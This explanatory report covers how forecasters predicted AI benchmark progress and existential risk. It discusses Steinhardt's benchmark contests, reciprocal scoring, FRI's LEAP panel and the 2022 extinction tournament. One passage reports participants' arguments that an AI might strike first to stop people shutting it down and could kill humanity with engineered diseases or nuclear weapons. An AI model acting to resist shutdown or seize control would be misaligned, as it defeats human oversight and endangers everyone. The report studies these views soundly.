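Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, so they could not always express how unsure they were. This may have affected the MMLU forecasts. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, wrote in his notes at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation, a measure of spread). He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to widen it. On MATH, he had not used all the width the software allowed, and he thought the result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

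The pay was poor. Each benchmark's pool came to about $80 per participant, or $20 for each yearly question, which does not pay for much research. Steinhardt had a partial check on whether this mattered, because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for its good record and interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group used different software that did not limit the width of its forecast. Even with better pay and software, it underestimated progress. It gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Google reached that score four years early.

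Forecasters also had very little data. MATH had come out only a few months earlier, and there seem to have been results for just two families of models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a straight line through them would have been almost meaningless. The lack of data excuses a poor median better than it excuses a narrow interval, since people with little data should spread their probability widely. Forecasters could also have learned from other benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. One of Steinhardt's readers argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, while admitting that this was easy to say afterwards. Forecasters who had data from many more benchmarks did better on one-year questions about 2025. For instance, Epoch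 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for a very hard mathematics test and a result of 40.7%.

Robustness improved about four points less than the crowd expected, so the four errors did not all come from underestimating AI progress. Steinhardt was worried that capabilities had advanced much faster than robustness, which matters for safety. However, one benchmark result that fell inside the crowd's interval is weak evidence for a general claim about safety research.

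If a calibrated crowd gives four independent 90% intervals, two or more will miss only about 5% of the time. But the intervals for MATH and MMLU were not independent, since both depended on how fast language models improved. The first year's results were strong evidence that the crowd had misjudged language models, but much weaker evidence about its skill at forecasting AI in general.

### The second year

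Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind, but no researcher had written down a forecast to prove it, so he published his own in July 2022. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an hour-long exercise in which he and his research group approached each benchmark from several angles.

For MATH, they first extended the past trend in a straight line, which gave 85%. Because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped and then levelled off, they cut the rate of improvement to 60% of its past value and got 71%. Next they listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way than majority vote to choose among its answers, and guessed how many points each would add. The total was about 21 points, which again gave 71%. They allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt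 then saw that Metaculus's median was 74% and raised his own to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

The table adds two simple baselines, calculated from the scores and rates of progress that he used, to the medians of July 2022:

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past trend continues | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
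| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to 82% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Steinhardt missed by an average of about 4 points and Hypermind's crowd by about 10. The straight line also missed by about 10, but with a different pattern of errors. It was as accurate as Steinhardt on MMLU, where progress had been fairly steady, but far too high on MATH, where a single jump had produced nearly all the past rise. His group beat the trend by recognising this difference between the benchmarks.

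In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus had been a little more optimistic on both, which hurt it less on MATH than it helped on MMLU. This was practically a tie, since there were only two questions and he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median.

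Hypermind clearly came last. Its MATH forecast did well, and Steinhardt thought it better than his own because its range was narrower and still contained the result. But on MMLU the result was again far outside Hypermind's range. In July, four weeks before the contest closed, Steinhardt had pointed out that a model combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already score 74.2%, above Hypermind's median.

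A participant in Hypermind's contest offered some reasons in a comment. The traders there seemed less informed, and the site displayed the current score next to the question, which could have kept ignorant forecasters' predictions low. The participant also wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the year before. Progress that looks unpredictable to a crowd is sometimes already known inside a company, and this participant had stayed out of the XPT's and Hypermind's MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

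The rules mattered here as much as they had for the Olympiad bets. Lightman and colleagues had set the MATH record by training GPT-4 to write its solutions in separate steps. Their paper also described a better method of choosing among answers, which added about ten points, but they had trained it on data that the question's rules excluded. With those points, the result would have been near 80%, and Hypermind, which had forecast 64.1%, would have looked poor on both benchmarks. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether a system with a calculator should count.

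### Experts and superforecasters on the same benchmarks

The XPT had asked its AI experts and superforecasters about MATH and MMLU too, but for 2024 and 2030. In the summer of 2023 Steinhardt could not score those forecasts, so he compared them with what Metaculus by then expected for 2024. A forecaster's 95th percentile should have about a 5% chance of being exceeded. These were the chances according to Metaculus:

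| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no figure given |

On this measure, both XPT groups had given too little probability to fast progress, and the superforecasters had given it less than the experts. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since people new to forecasting usually make their intervals too narrow.

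The superforecasters' first answers, given before they discussed the question with others, had been much lower. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had reached around the time they were answering. Some may have run out of time to look up Minerva's score. The experts may have looked better largely because they had already heard of it.

This provisionally ranked Metaculus and Steinhardt joint first, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The middle of the ranking depended on trusting a forecast from Metaculus, which was itself being ranked, though that forecast drew on an extra year of news. Metaculus had underestimated progress too. In July 2022, its median forecast for MATH in mid-2025 was 88%, a score AI passed by the end of 2024.

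The ranking changed Steinhardt's view, based a year earlier on hallway remarks, that researchers were worse at forecasting than professional forecasters. Researchers who wrote down numbers, with a little money at stake, had apparently beaten people selected for their forecasting records. He thought researchers who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than average, but he also attributed some of their success to effort. He concluded that experts could forecast well with some training and a reason to be accurate.

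## Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another

Forecasters in the benchmark contests could earn money for accuracy because their questions resolved within a few years. Such rewards would not be useful for forecasts about 2100, since many of the forecasters will be dead by then. If the forecast is about human extinction and extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect, so only the scores for survival count. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a probability of *q* gets a Brier score of *q*², and lower scores are better. A person who believes the chance is 10% would therefore do best by saying 0%, even though the Brier score normally rewards honesty.

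In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed combining two kinds of question. The first would ask about early signs of a long-range risk. These questions resolve soon, but the signs may turn out to have little to do with the risk. The second would ask people to predict what other good forecasters will say about the risk itself, which the organisers can check within days. Accuracy on the second kind is called intersubjective accuracy. Under a procedure called shadowing, every question that takes years to resolve would be paired with one about another team's median forecast.

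They expected quick feedback to make people more careful about distant events. In their illustration, forecasters scored only on outcomes keep 24% of their short-range accuracy when forecasting 25 years ahead, compared with 59% for forecasters scored on how well they predict one another. Both figures follow from assumed decay rates, which they said still needed testing.

### How the payment works

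Karger, Monrad and colleagues had set out the method five months earlier in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers divide the forecasters into two groups that do not communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

Suppose two groups of five people forecast the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Each person receives $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of difference between their forecast and the other group's median, with a minimum of $0.

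| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's forecasts | 2% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Payment | $96 | $99 | $99 | $36 | $0 |
| Group B's forecasts | 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| Payment | $84 | $91 | $99 | $75 | $0 |

Group A's median is 5% and group B's is 4%. The organisers can pay everyone the same day and publish the median of all ten forecasts, 4.5%, as the aggregate.

Squared distances barely distinguish between very small probabilities. Someone who says 0.1% when the other group's median is 1% loses only 81 cents, although the median is ten times higher. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore preferred logarithmic scores for existential risks.

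In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Contestants have an incentive to guess other people's opinions and ignore their own, and reciprocal scoring only works if its designers can remove that incentive.

### When honest effort is the best strategy

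The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters all expect one another to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. But they can also converge on a less accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of these answers is stable once everyone has settled on it. If Anna and Bob say 0, Charlie loses the prize by saying anything else.

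To rule out lazy answers, they assume that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that people who do the work expect others who do it to reach the same answer. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years give very different numbers.

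A more general model allows forecasters to care about the truth as well as the prize. Each person gets a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true answer, which becomes more precise with effort. They then choose the forecast *f* that minimises

α(*f* − truth)² + π(*f* − others' average)²,

where α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best choice is a weighted average:

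*f* = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

If the other forecasters' estimates are unbiased too, a person's best guess of the others' average is that person's own estimate. The two terms are then equal, and reporting honestly is the best strategy. A larger prize also makes more effort worthwhile.

The same formula gives a different result for someone who expects to disagree with the others. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 12%, expects the others to average 4%, and has α = 1 and π = 3. Their best forecast is (12 + 3 × 4)/4, or 6%. If the organisers triple the prize to encourage effort, π rises to 9 and the best forecast falls to 4.8%, closer to the consensus the forecaster expects.

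Karger and colleagues' main safeguard is to recruit superforecasters with a record of good calibration, which gives forecasters less reason to adjust for one another's biases. They also suggest large teams whose members share what they find, to reduce the problem of private information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so someone who has read it can expect the other team to know about it. But a team of twelve, the size they used in their own tournament, would miss it 28% of the time. Even if a team finds the article, its median forecast will move only if enough members are persuaded. To discourage laziness and collusion, they recommend making contributions to team discussions visible, keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

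### A randomised experiment

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast less accurately when they compete for a prize for matching others than when they compete for one for being right. They recruited 1,479 participants online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and new Covid cases in India.

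The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, regardless of their answers. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

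| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of prize improved accuracy. The two prize groups were almost equally accurate in their central forecasts. Across the full range of forecasts, including each person's high and low estimates, the matching group did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

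People asked to predict the panel seem mostly to have predicted the event. For the number of earthquakes on 30 June, the matching group's median was 133 and the accuracy group's was 130, while the superforecasters' was 180. The matching group's instructions encouraged this by stating that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The questions also resolved within four weeks, and each came with a link to past data. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on questions like these, but much weaker evidence about a question such as AI risk in 2100, where there is no past data to look up and participants may already know what the other group tends to think.

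### A tournament on questions that could never resolve

For the second test, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records how many Americans would die of Covid under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Such questions can never fully resolve, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that weren't adopted. The teams had to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad.

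After two weeks, the two teams ranked the policies very similarly by how many lives each would save in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83). Both had worked from published models and news reports, so the agreement could reflect shared sources as well as good judgement. Later research supported the forecasters' view that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had considered the most effective single policy.

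The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts did resolve. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual total was nearly 379,000. For 2021, their median was about 110,000 and their 95th percentile was 300,000, which the actual total passed before the end of September. There was no comparison team with a prize for accuracy, so the scoring method may not have caused these errors. But they show that two teams can agree closely on the effects of policies while sharing a badly mistaken view of the epidemic.

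In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven forecasters said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if that median was inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that it lacked. The adjustments were small, but the forecasters had been chosen partly to make misreporting unlikely.

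### Conventional wisdom and the correct minority

A person can predict other forecasters well just by knowing the conventional view. In the example with two groups, the forecaster who said 12% earned $36 and the one who said 3% earned $99. Neither payment would change if 12% later proved to be the better forecast. Someone with an unusual but correct argument has to persuade others quickly or hide their conclusion to get paid.

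This worry has a theoretical basis. Karger and colleagues cite Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who showed that paying two people for giving similar answers draws out their common knowledge. A fact that only one of them knows does not help that person predict the other's answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept much of this objection. They call intersubjective measures "imperfect proxies" and write that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They reply that the measures should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or predict events that do resolve. For instance, organisers could check whether people who predict their peers well one year also predict the next year's events well. They also argue that it is better to score people against forecasters with excellent records than against an arbitrary crowd.

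This reply is stronger for questions that will be resolved in a few years than for AI risk in 2100. Superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-range questions. If they share a mistaken view of AI, a forecaster who predicts them perfectly will repeat the mistake. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people with higher intersubjective accuracy tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. This could mean that they had better judgement, or only that their views were closer to the crowd's.

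Publishing the results creates another difficulty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that the method depends on teams not knowing each other's prior views. Once organisers publish superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, anyone in a later tournament can start from those estimates, and the prize gives little reason to move far from them.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Asking people to predict other people's answers also makes the results easy to misread. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario,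 at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

On average, the experts predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes. When FRI published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

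To see how the two numbers come apart, let *p* be a panellist's probability of rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would vote "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would do so if it did not. FRI scored the answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share:

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, the expected share is 28%. With the same *a* and *b*, an answer of 23% implies that *p* is 16%. Someone certain that progress will be moderate (*p* = 0) would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The expected share equals *p* only if the whole panel will vote correctly or its errors cancel out.

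Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem that month. The pseudonymous user titotal then worked through the mathematics and discussed it with FRI. By 2 December, FRI had changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI also accepted Bouchard's point that panellists would choose the nearest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in that scenario had happened.

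Correcting the report could not establish what the panellists had meant. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably had too, since the scenarios were more than three pages long. Some of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be probabilities after all, but nobody can tell how many.

FRI asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's votes will give a definite number to score forecasts against. Karger, who also worked on LEAP, added that a stubborn panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still usefully predict how the others would vote. titotal agreed that scoring was valuable but suggested also asking for the probability of each scenario, even if nobody could score those answers.

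A later LEAP question avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). An answer of 30% means a 30% chance of that majority verdict, which the panel could reach years after the technology arrives.

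## The 2022 tournament on existential risk (Karger et al., 2023)

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes were to devastate humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report of more than 750 pages. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but their forecasts hardly changed.

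Before the tournament, people who wanted a number for existential risk often cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview about the tournament with Karger, an economist and FRI's research director. In 2021, he and Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of such forecasts and found only scattered forecasts. Writing the definitions for their own survey took about six months, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The design drew on methods that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed in March 2022.

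### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a summary written with FRI. Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers in a similar summary of the AI results, but her own table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

To find experts, FRI wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged the applicants' publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took more experts on AI than on climate change because it had more questions about AI. Even so, only about 30 AI specialists forecast the risks from AI, and about ten nuclear specialists took part. Karger calls this a convenience sample of people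 willing to spend four months on the project.

### The four stages and the payments

Everyone had to forecast the long-range risks, including extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on matters such as AI benchmark scores and the cost of the largest AI training run. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
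2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and could revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise once more.

At every stage participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing. By Karger's estimate they wrote more than five million words.

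FRI set aside money to reward accuracy on the shorter-range questions, with bonuses due in 2024 and 2030. It also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For forecasts beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

Hadshar lists these incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys. But the headline medians come from participants' own probabilities of extinction, which they stated separately from their predictions of other people's. Karger says that participants were not paid based on their own probabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), doubts that the incentives distorted much, because he thinks people with good records and nothing to gain either way can generally be trusted to give their honest impressions.

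### What counted as a catastrophe or extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, about 800 million people today. Alexander is unsure whether anything in recorded history qualifies. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so it would count even if a few thousand people survived on a remote island.

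Neither of the XPT's definitions covers a future in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of AI systems. Ord's definition could, because it includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His 10% estimate for AI therefore covers more outcomes than the XPT's forecasts do.

### The forecasts

These are the medians at the end of the tournament. The expert median for "any cause" is taken across experts from all the fields, while the one for a particular risk is taken only across specialists in that risk.

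| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
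| Extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters in percentage points is widest for AI, at 2.6 for extinction by 2100 compared with about 0.5 for nuclear war. As a ratio, the gap on AI is not unusual, since the AI experts' figure is eight times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' is seven times. Karger thinks ratios are the right measure for someone who multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do, and percentage points are right for someone who wants to get a risk below 5% and needs to know how far it has to fall.

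The ratio for extinction from AI also shrinks as the horizon lengthens, from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The two groups therefore disagreed about how soon AI could cause extinction as well as whether it would.

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. It is only rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people in the first place.

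The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could hunt down survivors.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, less than half the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the overall median, and there may be other causes, but a figure like their 0.38% for AI is less precise than it looks.

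### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. The experts thought an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while the superforecasters said 2050. FRI also found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar shorter-range forecasts.

AI experts and superforecasters differed far more about the effects of capable AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks the superforecasters expected the economy to absorb AI gradually and under regulation.

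Hadshar summarises the teams' written arguments. Sceptics described killing everyone as a very hard logistical problem, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and not to give AI control of critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or new technologies, and might need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them much more efficiently. They also thought an AI might strike first to stop people from shutting it down.

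After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold, so doubts about whether AGI would arrive by 2070 explain only a small part of the disagreement. The comparison is imperfect because the later question covered human extinction from any cause, while the tournament question covered only extinction caused by AI. On the same assumption about AGI, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%.

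The disagreement had less effect on how participants would allocate resources. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, and superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war more than AI when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

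### Four months of argument

In the private first round, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All the narrowing came from the experts, since the drop in the superforecasters' median slightly widened the gap.

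Karger puts little weight even on this change. It is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if all the forecasts are independent, but forecasters who argue in teams for months influence one another. News about work on AI safety may also have reassured the experts. For the shorter-range questions, FRI had too few early forecasts to measure convergence properly.

Karger read the debates as they happened. In some, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. In others, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person changed their forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes at length, found that many of his colleagues saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why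 he disagreed.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, suggests that forecasts may have moved so little because participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Bayesians would instead weigh each new piece of evidence by the rules of probability. Seeking confirmation is safer when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. Consistent with this explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

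Neither finding is decisive. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that the short-range questions have little to do with long-range risk. If so, even an unbiased person who feared AI could give ordinary forecasts of next year's benchmarks and alarming ones for 2100. People also often overestimate how many others share their opinions, whether or not those opinions are right. Both findings are about the worried side, although the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

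Another obstacle may have been that the participants' views on AI were part of a wider outlook. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from nuclear war and biological threats as high. If someone's forecast rests on a general sense that the world is fragile, an argument about AI alone will not change it much. Karger points out that the correlation could also be reasonable, because advances in AI might make biological or nuclear disasters more likely.

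FRI went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their forecasts. By contrast, Metaculus users' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. If the XPT's superforecasters had moved in the same proportion, their estimate would have risen from 2.13% to about 5%, still less than half of the AI experts' 12%.

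### Why the best predictors of others were less worried

FRI also looked at the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores, meaning the people who best predicted what others would say. Their medians for 2100 were lower than their groups':

| | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
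| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk than the median superforecaster. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, these lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence of this link for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

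The scoring method alone could also produce this pattern. If experts assume that superforecasters think as they do, those with low estimates will predict superforecasters' forecasts well and those with high estimates will predict them badly, regardless of who is right about the risk. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which suggests that some of them made this mistake.

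Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits. The result is a weak reason for preferring the lower estimates, both because of this familiarity and because the top fifth included very few AI experts.

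The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the forecasts that can already be checked don't settle which group is right. Karger advises people to run their calculations with both groups' figures and see whether the answer changes. The answer changed for Matt Clancy, who had used the XPT to study whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh the dangers it creates.

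### The experts' ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI had recruited partly through its own professional contacts, so the experts' forecasts may reflect opinion within this movement more than opinion among AI researchers.

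Karger accepts much of this criticism. He would have liked to start from a defined population, as Katja Grace's surveys did with researchers who had published conference papers, but he was reassured that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier studies. The most worried specialists may also have stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters also told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, so those who did take part may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

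The nuclear forecasts are a rough check on whether ties to effective altruism explain why experts were more worried than superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement expected people in the movement to give low estimates for nuclear extinction, as Ord had done with his 0.1% for nuclear existential catastrophe. The XPT's nuclear experts gave 0.55%, more than five times as much for a narrower event, so ties to the movement do not easily explain the gap on nuclear risk. They could still explain part of the gap on AI, the subject the movement worries about most.

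Some participants also doubted the experts' knowledge. McCluskey wrote that he had noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, and that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any specialist he met. He had met only a small fraction of the participants, though.

### The experts who left

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader thought this showed that joining the tournament was an odd choice for an expert. Superforecasters were used to spending their free time this way, but the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. FRI did not test participants' personalities, so this is a guess.

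Karger considers the dropouts a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the final medians. The medians include forecasts from 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so FRI seems to have kept the last forecasts of people who left, which supports his view of the medians. But people who left could no longer be persuaded, so the tournament may understate how much people would have changed their minds if everyone had stayed. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, but this is hard to check.

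Losing so many experts also changed the debates. If the dropout rates apply to everyone who started, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained. The experts came from several fields, so a team discussing AI may have had very few AI specialists to defend the higher estimates.

### The discussion format

Participants who commented on the announcement described the tournament as slow and tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time this person had forgotten the subject. The team never felt to them like more than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He would have concentrated on a few central disagreements,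 such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

Karger agrees that FRI should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. Some of the conversations he read were excellent, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But he objects that critics can always say participants should have thought harder, and he believes the XPT's experts and superforecasters were more engaged than those in earlier studies. He also cites a later FRI project on AI, in which people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours and still converged very little. This suggests a better format would have produced better arguments but not necessarily agreement.

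### Statistics and very small numbers

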